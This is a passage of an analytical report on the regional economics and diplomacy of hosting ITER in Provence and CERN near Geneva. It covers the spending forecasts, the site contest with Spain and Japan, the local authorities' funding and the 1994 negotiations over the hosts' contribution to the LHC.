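| Spending in the region by ITER and its staff | 100 million euros a year during construction | More than 100 million a year from staff jobs alone (2023) |
| Jobs during construction | 1,400 indirect jobs in the region | 2,500 to 3,000 contractors' workers on site (2026) |
| ITER's own staff | About 1,000 once the reactor is running | About 1,250 before it runs (2026) |
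| International school | About 1,400 pupils | 907 pupils (2023–24) |

The spending forecast was too low. It covered both purchases from local builders and manufacturers and staff spending in shops, but contracts in the region alone exceeded it, averaging about 165 million euros a year up to 2021. This was partly because ITER became much more expensive. In 2006 the region's chambers of commerce expected it to cost 10 billion euros over 50 years, but Welcome Around ITER later put the cost at 20 billion.

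The 2023 figure for staff jobs comes from an ITER Organization publicity leaflet and matches the old forecast suspiciously well. It is still plausible, because the organisation's staff costs were 190 million euros in 2024, and its employees would reach 100 million by spending a little over half of that locally.

The jobs forecast is harder to judge. The forecast was for 1,400 indirect jobs in the region, but the count of workers on site includes some contractors' workers who come from elsewhere and leave when their task is finished, and it omits jobs in regional workshops and offices. The chambers of commerce also repeated the forecast as 1,400 "direct and indirect" jobs, which is a smaller promise because it includes ITER's own staff.

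ITER's delays have probably increased the region's income from construction, though they are much worse for the countries that pay for the project. At the forecast rate of 100 million euros a year, ten years of construction would have brought in 1 billion euros. If construction lasts from 2008 to 2035, the same rate gives 2.7 billion. The region has to wait longer for the operating phase, which was forecast to bring 135 million euros a year and 2,400 jobs, but it loses only the difference of 35 million euros a year while it waits.

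Individual firms can still suffer. Builders have less work now that the main structures are complete, and the ITER Organization reorganised its assembly contracts in 2023. Three consortia are competing to design and build the hot cells, where operators will handle radioactive components by remote control. After that, more of the work will be testing and maintenance. Belpomo expects outside firms to maintain ordinary equipment such as cooling circuits and electrical networks, and companies including Dalkia, SPIE and Assystem already have such contracts. At CERN, similar work goes mainly to firms from the host countries. But the ITER Organization would rather use the original manufacturers, many of which are abroad, for specialised equipment such as superconducting magnets.

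### What reaches the Geneva area

CERN's neighbours are the Swiss cantons of Geneva and Vaud and the French départements of Ain and Haute-Savoie. The French and Swiss shares of CERN's contracts can be a misleading guide to what these four areas receive. For example, electricity makes up a quarter of French firms' sales to CERN, but little of what CERN pays EDF is likely to stay in Ain.

For on-site services, the national shares instead understate what reaches the Geneva area. A Danish or Spanish contractor needs workers who can reach the site every day, so most of the wages go to people living around Geneva, even when the contract counts as Danish or Spanish.

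Salaries may matter even more than contracts. CERN had a budget of about 1.2 billion francs in 2023 and spent about 480 million of it on purchases, leaving roughly 740 million for salaries and other costs. If only a third of that 740 million became household spending near the laboratory, it would be almost 250 million francs, compared with the roughly 190 million that French and Swiss firms together received for supplies and on-site services. The one-third is only an illustration, because some of the 740 million does not go to staff, and staff also save, pay into pensions and spend money elsewhere.

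At CERN's 2023 forum for construction firms, 34 of the 48 companies on site were French or Swiss, which is another hint of local involvement. Lara attributed their large share to the nature of construction work. But attendance does not show who won contracts, and a Geneva firm can attend more easily than a Portuguese one.

CERN (2025) surveyed all 1,569 suppliers that it had paid more than 50,000 francs in 2022 and 2023, and 502 replied. Of these, 124 had their main office in Switzerland and 79 in France, or 40% in total. The hosts' long-term share of contract value is higher, at 54%, but the survey counts every firm equally, whatever the size of its contracts. Host firms may also have been more or less willing to reply than others, which would bias the 40% figure.

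A quarter of the respondents had hired staff because of their business with CERN. Hiring was more common among firms that provide services on the site, whose new employees probably live nearby. If firms in the host countries hired as often as the rest, about 50 of the 203 hired staff, but the survey did not ask how many people they hired. Firms with a main office in France or Switzerland also may not be near Geneva.

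### Costs and local opposition

Provence's local authorities agreed to pay 467 million euros towards ITER. Provence Promotion argued in 2012 that the economic benefits already exceeded this, since regional firms had won 490 million euros in contracts. The comparison is misleading because the contracts were revenue for private firms, which had to cover materials and wages from it, while the authorities would recover only the extra local taxes. It also leaves out what the authorities' money bought, such as the school and better roads, which residents can use whatever happens to the reactor.

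Residents also put up with more traffic. Lassagne and Loose warned that roads and public transport would have to cope with any further growth in commuting. The largest components travel to the site by road at night, and in 2025 a Chinese-built vessel for testing magnets took five nights to arrive.

The French state consulted the public only after ITER's partners had chosen the site in June 2005. CNDP, the French commission for public debate, held its meetings in the first months of 2006, when residents could still discuss roads, housing and safety but could no longer affect the choice of site. On the day the debate closed, the regional prefect, Christian Frémont, defended this order. He suggested that if the debate had come first, the partners would probably have looked for a less complicated country that could say yes or no at once. His remark implies that the government saw an early debate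 as a threat to the bid.

Greenpeace France has called ITER a scientific mirage and a financial black hole. This criticism concerns the whole project and would apply equally if the reactor were in Japan.

Residents can formally raise safety concerns through the Cadarache local information commission, which the département set up under French nuclear law. It covers both ITER and the neighbouring research centre. The ITER Organization must ask for the commission's opinion on each yearly safety report, according to the organization's *Rapport d'information 2025 sur la sûreté nucléaire et radioprotection du site ITER* (2026). The commission publishes its opinions in its own magazine, but the national safety authority inspects the site and authorises the work.

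### What the local business bodies asked for

The French state was organising local support for ITER by April 2002, three years before the site was chosen. That month, the prefect created a regional committee to prepare the local authorities' funding, along with plans for roads, schools and housing.

The main business network, the ITER Industrial Committee, also belongs to a state body. It has about 300 member companies, follows calls for tenders and promotes its members' skills to Fusion for Energy. The committee is part of Agence ITER France, a unit of about 20 people at the CEA that manages France's payments to ITER. Member firms can therefore easily reach the officials who handle French commitments to the project. CERN's liaison officers, by contrast, represent whole countries.

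Most of the network's public activity is about finding business. Its ITER Business Forum in Marseille in April 2025 drew 1,200 people from 630 companies, according to ITER Organization's *ITER Business Forum in Marseille*. The Aix-Marseille authority contributed 30,000 euros, about 3% of the cost, on the grounds that foreign contractors look for reliable partners close to the site. risingSUD, the region's development agency, uses ITER partly to attract companies that may never work on fusion. Its *Fusion meets Innovation* (2025) invited participants to a side event on other nuclear work in the region, such as small reactors and the maintenance of existing power stations.

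Agence ITER France and the chambers of commerce also run a smaller event for suppliers, which more than 300 people attended in 2023 (Agence ITER France, 2023). The programme for July 2026 (Agence ITER France, *Les rencontres ITER*) has sessions on ITER's purchasing rules, subcontracting and recruiting when workers are scarce.

The chambers of commerce set out their demands most fully in Chambre Régionale de Commerce et d'Industrie Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur-Corse's *Implantation d'ITER* (2006). They gave ITER their "total support" and promised to help firms prepare for its tenders. Then they asked for a long list of transport projects:

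- completion of the A51 motorway towards Grenoble, and a new motorway link from the site towards the Riviera
- a high-speed railway along the coast
- electrification of the old single-track line through the Durance valley, and a tunnel to connect it to Turin

They also wanted a network of business parks, including 50 hectares next to ITER for low-carbon energy firms. Only the French state and local authorities could grant most of these requests. The chambers openly described ITER as an additional argument for projects that the region needed anyway, and they did not ask for a say in how ITER was run.

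Local firms do not all have the same interests, either. In 2024 the region and the chambers published *La filière nucléaire en Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur*, a study of nuclear subcontractors based on 25 interviews. The firms described a closed market in which companies all know one another and hear about work through personal contacts. Small firms feared that the big customers would deal only with large contractors, which would then push down their subcontractors' prices and pay them late. They also complained of losing workers to larger companies that pay better. ITER is one of the four main customers in the study, along with EDF, the CEA and the nuclear fuel company Orano, so the complaints are not specifically about ITER.

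Région Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur (2024) recommended improving the industry's image, expanding training, recruiting more widely and making it easier to travel to nuclear sites and find lodging nearby. To help firms get contracts, it suggested training subcontractors for a nuclear quality certificate that some customers require. Despite these complaints, it did not call for ITER to change its purchasing rules in favour of small local firms.

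In public, the business bodies have asked for contracts, workers and better transport, but not for a say in how ITER is run. Any private pressure through the prefect, the CEA or members of parliament would not appear in public documents.

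## What France paid and conceded to get ITER

ITER had no contracts to award when France began competing to host it, so the project's early supporters in Provence acted on what they expected to gain. Local authorities there offered 467 million euros to help bring the reactor to Cadarache. But the rival sites in Spain and Japan also had keen local supporters, and both countries received compensation when they agreed to let France host the reactor.

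### How Provence came to offer money

Some politicians wanted ITER in Provence well before the winning bid. In the 1990s Maurice Janetti, a member of the French National Assembly, asked why the government had given up an earlier bid and whether the decision was final, pointing to the jobs the project could create in the region. The question seems to have had little immediate effect, because France did not propose Cadarache to its partners until July 2000.

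A year later Roger Pizot, the mayor of Saint-Paul-lez-Durance, suggested that local governments help pay, according to ITER Organization's *Return on investment*. The French state then did much of the persuading. In June 2002 René Pellat, the state's commissioner for atomic energy, told the council of the Bouches-du-Rhône département that France could not have ITER without its help. The council voted 152 million euros that year, as Arnoux (2012) recounts in *Council president renews his commitment to ITER*. Here a national official was pressing local politicians, which is the reverse of the claim about host constituencies.

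The state needed money from local governments because it was reluctant to spend more of its own. When French officials presented their bid in July 2003, they told the ITER Site Analysis Group (2003), a panel that compared the French and Spanish sites for the European Commission, that local governments would pay half of France's share of the construction cost and the national government would provide no additional funds. The other half would come from savings in the research budget, including those from closing Tore Supra, the CEA's own fusion experiment at Cadarache.

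By autumn 2004 France had promised 457 million euros, all of it from local authorities. The state had not yet budgeted any money for ITER, according to Le Hir's *Le Monde* article *Engine ITER with the forceps* (2004).

The regional prefect, Christian Frémont, later said that ITER would not have come to Cadarache unless all the local governments had agreed to pay (Griffith 2006, *Financial agreement in support of ITER signed by French regional authorities*). He had reason to flatter the signatories, and their money came to only about a tenth of the estimated construction cost. But the French bid did depend on that money while the state refused to provide new funds.

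### Cadarache against Vandellòs

By June 2002 Canada, France, Japan and Spain had offered sites for ITER, as Physics World reported in *Three more nations offer to host $4bn fusion experiment*. The EU had a better chance with a single candidate, so it had to choose between Cadarache and Vandellòs, on the Spanish coast south of Tarragona.

The Site Analysis Group found few important differences between Cadarache in France and Vandellòs in Spain. Cadarache had a large nuclear research centre with experience of running a fusion experiment, which would reduce the risk of delays and extra costs. Vandellòs would be cheaper to build on. The French government's consultants estimated the saving at 34 million euros and the Spanish government's consultants at 274 million, and the group considered both figures extreme.

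The group also found strong political backing and public acceptance around both sites. Spain's parliament had endorsed the country's bid by 284 votes to 5, and the government had promised new money for ITER on top of planned increases in research spending. The group called both bids outstanding and recommended neither.

The EU's research ministers could have chosen Europe's candidate site by a simple majority, but the Commission wanted to avoid a divisive vote. Its spokesperson said it was looking for "a package of concessions acceptable to all parties", according to *European candidate for ITER site may have to be decided by vote*, from the EU's research news service, CORDIS. In November 2003 the Spanish prime minister, José María Aznar, wrote to the Commission's president and offered to double Spain's payment if ministers chose Vandellòs (Agence Europe's *Spain announces it is ready to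 double its financial contribution to Iter* (2003)). The offer would have raised the payment from 450 million to 900 million euros, according to Physics World's *EU backs France as ITER site*.

On 26 November the ministers nevertheless chose Cadarache unanimously. They also decided unanimously to place the European agency for ITER, now F4E, in Spain. Both decisions appear in the Council record that Times Higher Education published as *International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor Provisional Version* (2003).

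Spain had a cheaper site and made a large last-minute offer but still lost, so money alone did not decide the contest. Diplomacy and the expertise at Cadarache probably mattered too. Modern Power Systems' *The fusion race is on* reports that the French bid won vital support from the British prime minister, Tony Blair. It is hard to see what Cadarache's local supporters contributed at this stage that those of Vandellòs did not.

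Spain's compensation has turned out to be valuable, because most of F4E's administrative spending probably stays in Spain. The EU budget covers most of F4E's costs, so France did not have to pay for this concession alone. But the concession left F4E, which awards Europe's ITER contracts, outside France.

### Cadarache against Rokkasho

Canada withdrew in December 2003, which left Cadarache and Rokkasho, a village in northern Japan that already had several nuclear fuel facilities. China and Russia supported the French site, while the United States and South Korea supported the Japanese one, according to Physics Today's *Deal Puts ITER in Europe, Compensates Japan* (2005). Ministers met near Washington just before Christmas but did not agree.

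Europe and Japan had each promised to pay 48% of the construction cost if they got the reactor, so neither could win on the size of its contribution (Augereau, Le Hir and Pedroletti (2003), *Europe et Japon au coude-à-coude pour accueillir le réacteur ITER*). In Le Hir's view, the United States backed Japan to punish France for opposing the Iraq war, though the US government never said so.

In September 2004 the French research minister, François d'Aubert, offered to double France's contribution to 914 million euros, or 20% of the construction cost. Le Hir reported that the government planned to ask Provence's local authorities for about half of the increase. That would have raised their total to about 685 million euros.

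In February 2005 the government told parliament that France would pay the extra money only if the project went ahead without some of its partners (Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 51465*). In that case the EU would pay up to 40%, France 20%, China and Russia 10% each, and new partners the remaining 20%. François Loncle, the deputy who had asked about the offer, called the offer a disguised threat. Japan and its supporters stayed in the project, so France never had to pay the doubled sum.

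According to a Japanese business daily cited by AFP in *Japan To Ask EU To Joint Host Revolutionary Nuclear Reactor Report* (2005), the Japanese government feared that Aomori, the prefecture that includes Rokkasho, might refuse to store spent nuclear fuel if the government publicly gave up its bid. Aomori could therefore threaten to withhold something the national government needed, whereas Provence's authorities had mainly offered money.

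According to the same report, Japan planned to ask for the title of "joint host". It did not get the title, but Rokkasho now has a fusion research institute. QST's *About Broader Approach* describes the joint projects with Europe. A local area can apparently gain something even when its country loses the bid to host the main project.

### What Japan received

European and Japanese negotiators agreed on the terms in Geneva on 5 May 2005, almost two months before the parties named the site. Their text, the *Joint Paper* (Ministerial Meeting for ITER, 2005), sets out the roles of "the Host" and "the non-Host" without saying which side was which. In principle, each side had to write terms it could accept in either role, so the concessions give some idea of what both thought the site was worth.

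The negotiators may already have expected Cadarache to win. President Jacques Chirac said that month that France was about to succeed, which surprised even the Commission, according to the news site SpaceWar. D'Aubert announced a "technical agreement" on the day of the Geneva meeting, but Japan immediately denied that there was one (CORDIS's *France and Japan disagree over outcome of ITER meeting*). The six parties chose Cadarache in Moscow on 28 June, with Euratom as the Host and Japan as the non-Host.

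| Subject | Europe, as Host | Japan, as non-Host |
|---|---|---|
| Construction cost | 50%, plus site preparation | 10% |
| Components supplied | 40% | 20% |
| Staff of the ITER Organization | 40% | 20% |
| Director-General | Supports a suitable Japanese candidate | Proposes the candidate |
| Headquarters functions | Shares them with Japan | Hosts some, including many Council meetings |
| Joint projects in Japan | 339 million euros | 339 million euros |
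| A later demonstration reactor | Supports Japan as its site if countries build it together | May offer a site |

Japan would supply a share of the components twice as large as its share of the cost, a return ratio of 2.0. Europe's ratio would be 0.8. Without hosting the reactor, Japan negotiated about the same ratio that France has since reached through F4E's contracts. The comparison is loose because Japan's ratio uses the estimated value of components and France's uses payments to contractors.

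Europe had to buy the extra components from Japan out of its own contribution. They were worth about 457 million euros, based on the construction cost of 4,570 million estimated at the time. The two sides would choose them together, based on Japan's wishes. Japanese factories could make magnets or heating equipment but could hardly do the building work in Provence, so the loss probably fell on high-technology manufacturers across Europe rather than on French construction firms.

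The joint projects, known as the Broader Approach, could include a centre for computer simulations, work on materials for fusion reactors and a smaller fusion experiment. Europe could contribute equipment as well as cash, so some of its 339 million euros could still go to European firms.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision concerning the conclusion, by the Commission* (2006) called the understanding with Japan "instrumental" in settling the dispute. According to SpaceWar, the Japanese daily Mainichi Shimbun reported that Japan told the Europeans it would give way after securing a research facility and 20% of the jobs. But compensation may not have been Japan's only reason. Yasuo Shimomura, who led the international ITER team, told Physics Today that Japan conceded because it wanted ITER to go ahead and further delay would have harmed the project.

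Some people in Japan thought the compensation was worth less than the reactor. The Japan Times' *Lost ITER bid elicits mixed reactions* (2005) reports a complaint that Japan would miss the chance to build up technology for future reactors and motivate young researchers.

### What France paid, and who in France paid it

France's direct contribution to construction came to 735 million euros in 2000 prices, according to the Commission particulière du débat public's *Le dossier du débat public* (2006), the information file for the public debate on ITER. Of this, 548 million was for building the reactor, 105 million for preparing the site and its access roads, 55 million for the international school and 27 million for regional development. France also provided 180 hectares of land for free and expected to pay 24 million euros a year during 20 years of operation.

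The 548 million euros covered 12% of the construction cost, and the EU budget was to cover 38%. EU governments had limited the EU budget's share to 40%, so France had to make up the rest of what Europe had promised. Other members can therefore make a host pay even when they support it. CERN's members made a similar demand of France and Switzerland in the 1990s, before approving the Large Hadron Collider.

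When India joined as the seventh party in December 2005, the pledges rose to 110% of the estimated cost, so each party at first had to pay only ten-elevenths of its pledge. The parties kept the rest as a reserve, which the ITER Council could call on only by a unanimous decision. Europe, which had pledged 50% of the cost, therefore pays five-elevenths of it today.

Eight local authorities supplied 467 million of the 735 million euros, or 64%. The state and the CEA covered the rest.

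| Authority | Million euros | Purposes given in 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur region | 152 | Reactor 70, school 55, Durance valley railway 15, land 12 |
| Bouches-du-Rhône | 152 | Road for ITER's components 46, other purposes not itemised |
| Pays d'Aix, a group of communes around Aix | 75 | Not itemised |
| Var | 30 | Not itemised |
| Vaucluse | 28 | Not itemised |
| Alpes-Maritimes | 15 | Not itemised |
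| Alpes-de-Haute-Provence | 10 | Not itemised |
| Hautes-Alpes | 5 | Not itemised |

The school, road, railway and land account for 128 million euros. The other 339 million probably went to the reactor. If so, local taxpayers financed more than 7% of its estimated construction cost, including components that firms elsewhere would make. The division changed later. According to ITER, Bouches-du-Rhône put 72 million of its 152 million into the road.

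Alpes-de-Haute-Provence and Hautes-Alpes also agreed to pay, although they ranked 92nd and 93rd of France's 96 mainland départements by economic output. They pledged about 62 and 36 euros per inhabitant, compared with 76 euros in Bouches-du-Rhône.

### The economic case for the local money

Local politicians justified the spending mainly as good for business and jobs. Jean-Noël Guérini, president of the Bouches-du-Rhône council, called ITER "a unique opportunity to boost the economic development of our region". When the EU chose Cadarache in 2003, the mayor of Marseille, Jean-Claude Gaudin, welcomed the decision as good news for jobs (WebTimeMedias' *Projet Iter Cadarache choisi comme candidat de l'Europe*).

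The official forecasts in the debate file implied that ITER and its staff would spend 3.7 billion euros in the region over thirty years, about eight times the 467 million the authorities were paying. But to get that money back, the authorities would have had to collect almost 13% of this spending in extra local taxes.

The file also included an estimate of about 20,000 potential jobs by 2015 from a regional energy programme covering solar, wind and nuclear power. ITER was only one of the programme's projects. A reader could easily have credited ITER with far more jobs than the 1,400 indirect ones forecast for its construction.

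Once work began, supporters pointed to the contracts local firms had won. By 2012, firms in Bouches-du-Rhône had won contracts worth 454 million euros, three times the département's pledge. A few years later, firms in Alpes-de-Haute-Provence had won more than 30 million euros, also three times that département's pledge, and the ITER Organization called the local contributions a sound investment. This again counts firms' revenue as a return on public money, but the argument may still have persuaded voters. The regional council later promised another 43 million euros, according to the ITER Organization's *Provence Region pledges an extra EUR 43 million to ITER*.

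Expected business thus helped create a local coalition willing to pay for ITER, and actual contracts gave it a reason to keep paying. The coalition's money made the French bid cheaper for the state. But similar coalitions around Vandellòs and Rokkasho did not get the reactor, so local support alone cannot explain why France won.

### Which kinds of control France gained

France secured the site, which the ITER Agreement fixes in Provence. But it cannot count on hosting the next machine, because Europe has promised to support Japan as the site of a jointly built demonstration reactor.

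The Agreement came into force in 2007 for 35 years, and the ITER Council can extend it by up to ten more, to 2052, if all members agree. The current schedule runs to 2059. To complete it, the parties will have to negotiate again, and any of them could ask for something in return.

France did not gain control of ITER's budget. The settlement with Japan required a voting system that would prevent the host from dominating. During construction, Euratom pays more than 45% of the cost but has three of the nine votes, and the other six members can outvote it if they all agree.

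France did not get to write the purchasing rules either. In the debate file, the state committed to making sure that French industry benefits fully from ITER, which fits the part of the claim in which a government acts for local business. But the French government had to work through F4E, where other countries also have votes. French firms have done well at F4E mainly because the buildings had to be in France.

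Europe initially gave up the top post, that of Director-General. In November 2005 the parties chose a Japanese diplomat, Kaname Ikeda, as the first to hold it, and another Japanese candidate, Osamu Motojima, succeeded him. A French candidate, Bernard Bigot, got the job in 2015. He had been France's High Commissioner for Atomic Energy when Cadarache won the site, but his appointment needed the agreement of every party, including those that had supported Rokkasho. By 2025 an Italian, Pietro Barabaschi, held the post.

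France's strongest power over ITER still comes from the reactor's location. Because the reactor is in France, France's nuclear safety authority can block work on it under French law, regardless of who wins the contracts. The European Commission noted that ITER's diplomatic privileges do not exempt it from French nuclear law.

As host, France must also take over and dismantle the facilities after ITER shuts down and the ITER Organization has spent five years deactivating it. The parties are to build up a fund for this work while ITER operates. They estimated the fund at 530 million euros in 2000 prices, and France appears to carry the risk that the work will cost more.

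## How CERN's other members responded to the hosts' advantage

France paid extra for ITER partly because it had to beat rival sites. CERN's hosts had no rivals in 1994, because the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) was going into a tunnel CERN had already dug for an earlier accelerator. The other members still made France and Switzerland pay more than their normal share before approving the LHC. Later they relied more on CERN's purchasing rules, which have helped some countries with low returns but have probably taken little business from the hosts.

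### Germany and Britain hold up the vote

In spring 1994 CERN estimated that the LHC would cost it 2,660 million francs. Most of this would fit within its expected budget, but starting research by 2002 would take another 500 million. CERN hoped to get the money mainly from non-members whose physicists would use the machine, and named extra payments by the host states as another possible source. But the non-members were unlikely to commit until the members had approved the project.

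The Council endorsed the LHC in principle on 15 April, with 18 countries in favour and Spain abstaining (CERN, 1994). Formal approval was due on 24 June. Hubert Curien, the French president of the Council, asked the countries that were ready to vote to do so, and 17 of the 19 members voted in favour. Germany and the United Kingdom said they needed a little more time.

According to CERN (1994), five of the 17 members that voted yes (Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal and Sweden) still needed their governments to confirm their votes. That left 12 firm votes, one short of the two-thirds of all members that many of CERN's more important decisions require. The five would probably have confirmed, so the yes side could have tried to go ahead without the two large payers. Instead, the Council left its session open and waited for those two countries.

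Baroness Blatch, a British education minister, told the House of Lords in July that the delay arose because Britain and Germany wanted a special contribution from the hosts (Hansard, 1994). She also complained about the voting rules. Four countries supplied 70% of CERN's money, but ten others that together supplied 8% could vote for an increase in spending.

Another peer, Lord Morris, asked what the government was doing to make sure British companies benefited. Blatch replied only that the government wanted them to. Britain publicly demanded that the hosts pay more, not that British firms get more of the orders.

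### From 82 to 200 million francs

Britain and Germany asked the hosts for 290 million francs, 10% of the construction cost, which the British government by then put at 2.9 billion. In November a British minister, Robert Hughes, told the House of Commons that the payment would reflect the "considerable benefits" of hosting CERN. He said that other members supported the demand and that 10% was the norm for large international facilities (Hansard, 1994). He did not quantify the benefits or mention contracts, so he may also have been thinking of salaries and local spending. Germany also argued that the hosts should pay more because they gained more, according to Down To Earth's *Breaks in particle accelerator* (1994).

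The 10% figure came from two other laboratories, a synchrotron in Grenoble and a fusion experiment at Culham in England. France and Switzerland replied that these were not true international organisations like CERN, and that nothing in CERN's constitution obliged its hosts to pay extra. Physics Today (1994) reported this exchange and also that the hosts had made modest, unpublicised extra payments before.

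| Position in 1994 | Million francs | Share of the 2.9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| British and German demand | 290 | 10% |
| Hosts' first offer | 82 | 2.8% |
| Hosts' second offer, by the end of September | 138 | 4.8% |
| December settlement | about 200 | 6.9% |

The Council approved the LHC by consensus on 16 December and "noted with gratitude" that France and Switzerland would make voluntary contributions (CERN, 1994). Lorenzo Foà, CERN's research director, put these at about 200 million francs and wrote in *Meeting an Unprecedented Challenge* (1995) that they would be adjusted for rising prices after 1998. The hosts therefore paid more than twice their first offer, and Britain and Germany settled for about two-thirds of what they had asked for.

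The hosts probably gave way because they had the most to lose from a long delay. CERN was counting on money from outside Europe, and the head of Japan's particle physics laboratory had warned that interest there might fade if the Europeans kept quarrelling. Germany probably had less to lose, since it had a large particle physics laboratory of its own, DESY in Hamburg. Britain may not have been keen on another big machine at CERN either. Luciano Maiani, a physicist in Italy's delegation to the Council in 1994 who later ran CERN, suspected that Britain and other northern countries had wanted the previous accelerator to be the last (interview in *The LHC Timeline*, Maiani and Bonolis 2017).

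The German delay involved other issues besides the hosts' contribution. Maiani guesses that DESY's director doubted whether the LHC's magnets would work, and the first long prototype reached CERN just before the December meeting. Germany also had a policy of not raising its payments to international science projects, and the second-ranking official in its research ministry was said to dislike big science. To reduce the cost, CERN's management proposed building the LHC in two stages, at first with only two-thirds of the main magnets, so it is impossible to say whether 200 million francs from the hosts would have been enough without the cheaper design.

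### The extra payments compared with the contracts

Much of the hosts' contribution came as work, land and construction instead of cash. A 2001 article reprinted in CERN Courier's *Collaboration* (2008) lists the special contributions to the LHC:

- French national laboratories, including those of the CEA, supplied 218 person-years of work on magnets, thermometers and cooling.
- The Rhône-Alpes region was to supply about 90 person-years of work by young engineering graduates.
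- Ain provided land for an assembly hall next to CERN, and Haute-Savoie contributed design work on electronics.
- The Swiss federal government and the canton of Geneva paid for a 2.5-kilometre tunnel that carries protons into the LHC.

Assuming for illustration that a person-year cost 150,000 francs, the French work would have been worth about 46 million. Most of this spending stayed in French laboratories. The Swiss money may also have stayed nearby, since French and Swiss firms win nearly all of CERN's civil engineering contracts. The contributions saved CERN money, but they cost the host economies less than a cash payment that CERN could have spent in Germany or Italy.

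The extra contribution was small compared with the contracts. French and Swiss firms won 54% of CERN's orders from 1999 to 2024, or about 206 million francs a year more than their countries' 18% of the contributions would have earned them under strict *juste retour*. The whole extra contribution equalled about one year of that excess. Over the 26 years the excess came to more than 5 billion francs, although that includes orders unrelated to the LHC.

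However, the governments that paid could recover only the extra taxes. After allowing for supply chains, the hosts' excess share of value added was about 140 million francs a year. If the French and Swiss authorities collected a third of that in taxes, they would recover 200 million francs in a little over four years. It would actually take longer, because many of the people who worked on CERN's orders would have earned money and paid taxes elsewhere anyway.

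For this price the hosts secured CERN's main machine for decades. The Director-General, Chris Llewellyn Smith, described the decision as a 20-year commitment. France and Switzerland avoided the risk that CERN would have no major project after its existing accelerator closed. No other country was trying to take the site from them.

### More votes for the large payers

The December settlement also addressed Blatch's complaint about voting. The Council now needed a "double majority" for decisions on the annual budget, medium-term funding and adjustments for inflation. More than half of the members had to vote in favour, and those members had to provide 70% of the contributions.

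Members that together paid more than 30% could therefore block a budget. Germany paid 22.5%, so it needed only one or two allies. France also gained from the change, but as a large payer rather than as a host. Switzerland, which has paid an average of 3.6% since 1999, gained almost nothing.

CERN's *Approval of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) Project*, a draft prepared for the June meeting, would have given small countries a veto too. A single objection could have stopped any increase in members' planned contributions, except for inflation. The Council would also have decided how CERN used any additional contributions, on a proposal from the management, so paying extra would not have entitled France or Switzerland to choose what the money was for.

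CERN (2011) still applied the 70% threshold to the contributions of the members present and counted abstentions as votes against. Under the same threshold, with every member present, Germany and the United Kingdom could together block a budget because their 2026 contributions total 35.5%. The two hosts contribute 16.7%, so they would need the United Kingdom, Germany or several smaller members on their side to block one.

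The members also protected their own budgets. They froze contributions from 1995 to 1997 and planned to raise them by 1% a year after that, while assuming inflation of 2%. On those assumptions, contributions would lose about 12% of their real value by 2004. CERN expected its staff to shrink from 3,000 to 2,300 within ten years, which would reduce what employees spent around Geneva.

Germany and Spain, which were not hosts, won relief on their contributions. The Council kept Germany's share at 22.5%, a discount it had received after reunification, until the end of 1998. Spain, which owed 148 million francs for 1992 and 1993, agreed in June to repay the debt with interest, and the Council cut its contributions by an average of 23% over five years. France and Switzerland were the only members that had to pay more than their normal share.

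### Germany asks for another cut

In the summer of 1996 Germany asked for a further reduction because of the cost of reunification. According to Maiani, it wanted to pay 8.5% less for two years and 9.3% less after that. Britain joined in by calling for a cheaper LHC. Italy and other members insisted that any cut apply to all members, not just Germany.

According to CERN, the Council agreed in December to a general cut that included a 7.5% reduction in members' annual contributions but preserved the money for the LHC. Maiani estimates that the cuts took 600 to 700 million francs from CERN during construction, at least three times what the hosts had promised to add. He recalls that CERN's staff protested. The United States was also unhappy, because it had offered money to improve the machine, not to save the members money.

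The cut also saved the hosts money. If they paid 18% of the contributions, as they did on average from 1999, they saved about 110 to 130 million francs, which would have offset more than half of their extra payment for the LHC. Germany, with a 22.5% share, would have saved 135 to 160 million.

Germany did not get the separate discount it asked for, but it forced a reduction that CERN's management did not want. The hosts had no comparable success with the budget in these years. They did not control the top posts either. Curien, the Council's president, was French, and Maiani credits him with a crucial role in the negotiations with Germany, but the Council chose Maiani to succeed him. Maiani also succeeded Llewellyn Smith, who was British, as Director-General.

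The Council approved the full LHC in a single stage the same day it agreed to the cut, because non-members had by then offered enough help. Japan contributed about 160 million francs, according to CERN Courier, though Maiani remembers 300 million. He also recalls that the Japanese suggested spending the money in Japan, and that Japanese firms received orders for part of the superconducting cable. A country with no vote at CERN could evidently link its payments to orders for its own industry.

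### The liaison officers ask for stronger purchasing rules

The 1994 settlement, as CERN announced it, did not change how CERN awarded contracts. CERN already had rules to help firms from low-return countries while it was buying parts for the LHC, but Bastianin and Del Bo found no clear sign that the rules worked. By 2014 it was measuring returns on supplies against a target, and the current targets for supplies and on-site services were in place by 2022.

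The pressure to do more came partly from the industrial liaison officers (ILOs), who represent each member's firms. In 2018 their ILO Forum drafted recommendations to CERN's management, titled *Best practices ideas for improvement of industrial return*. The officers complained that many technical staff kept their own lists of suppliers or simply used "previously known and often local suppliers", which put newcomers at a disadvantage. This supports the idea that host firms benefit from familiarity, but the officers' job is to win contracts for their countries, and the draft gives no figures.

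They asked CERN to:

- visit firms in countries with low returns first, and make reports on such visits available to all staff
- hold information days for industry before complicated tenders, as Fusion for Energy does
- use limited tendering more often, especially for simpler goods such as those in CERN's stores
- report the industrial return of each department, so that liaison officers could see where their firms were doing badly

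The forum did not ask for strict *juste retour* or a ceiling on French and Swiss contracts. The draft records no objection from either host, but it is a list of proposals, not the minutes of a debate.

CERN has since done some of what the officers wanted. It now holds thematic days on subjects such as cooling systems and precision machining. Limited tendering has become more common, and CERN's procurement strategy for 2025 to 2030 includes a target of at least 20 such tenders a year. In the strategy, CERN also promises separate plans for finding suppliers in poorly balanced countries.

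Two of the 16 limited tenders that Unnervik counted in 2022 were for computer servers and disk storage, and those two led to six contracts. Among goods, Swiss firms have been strongest in electronics and computers. CERN was therefore willing, at least for some orders, to exclude Swiss products from a market that mattered to Swiss suppliers.

CERN has not gone further partly because a strict return rule (*juste retour*) would limit its choice of suppliers. OECD's *Report on the Impacts of Large Research Infrastructures on Economic Innovation* (2014) gives the risks of *juste retour* as one reason for developing difficult equipment, such as the LHC's magnets, inside the laboratory. It also notes that cash contributions let CERN decide how much control over its contractors to demand in a tender. Members that want a working accelerator have reason to preserve that freedom, even if their own firms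 lose some orders.

### The unanimous vote of June 2024

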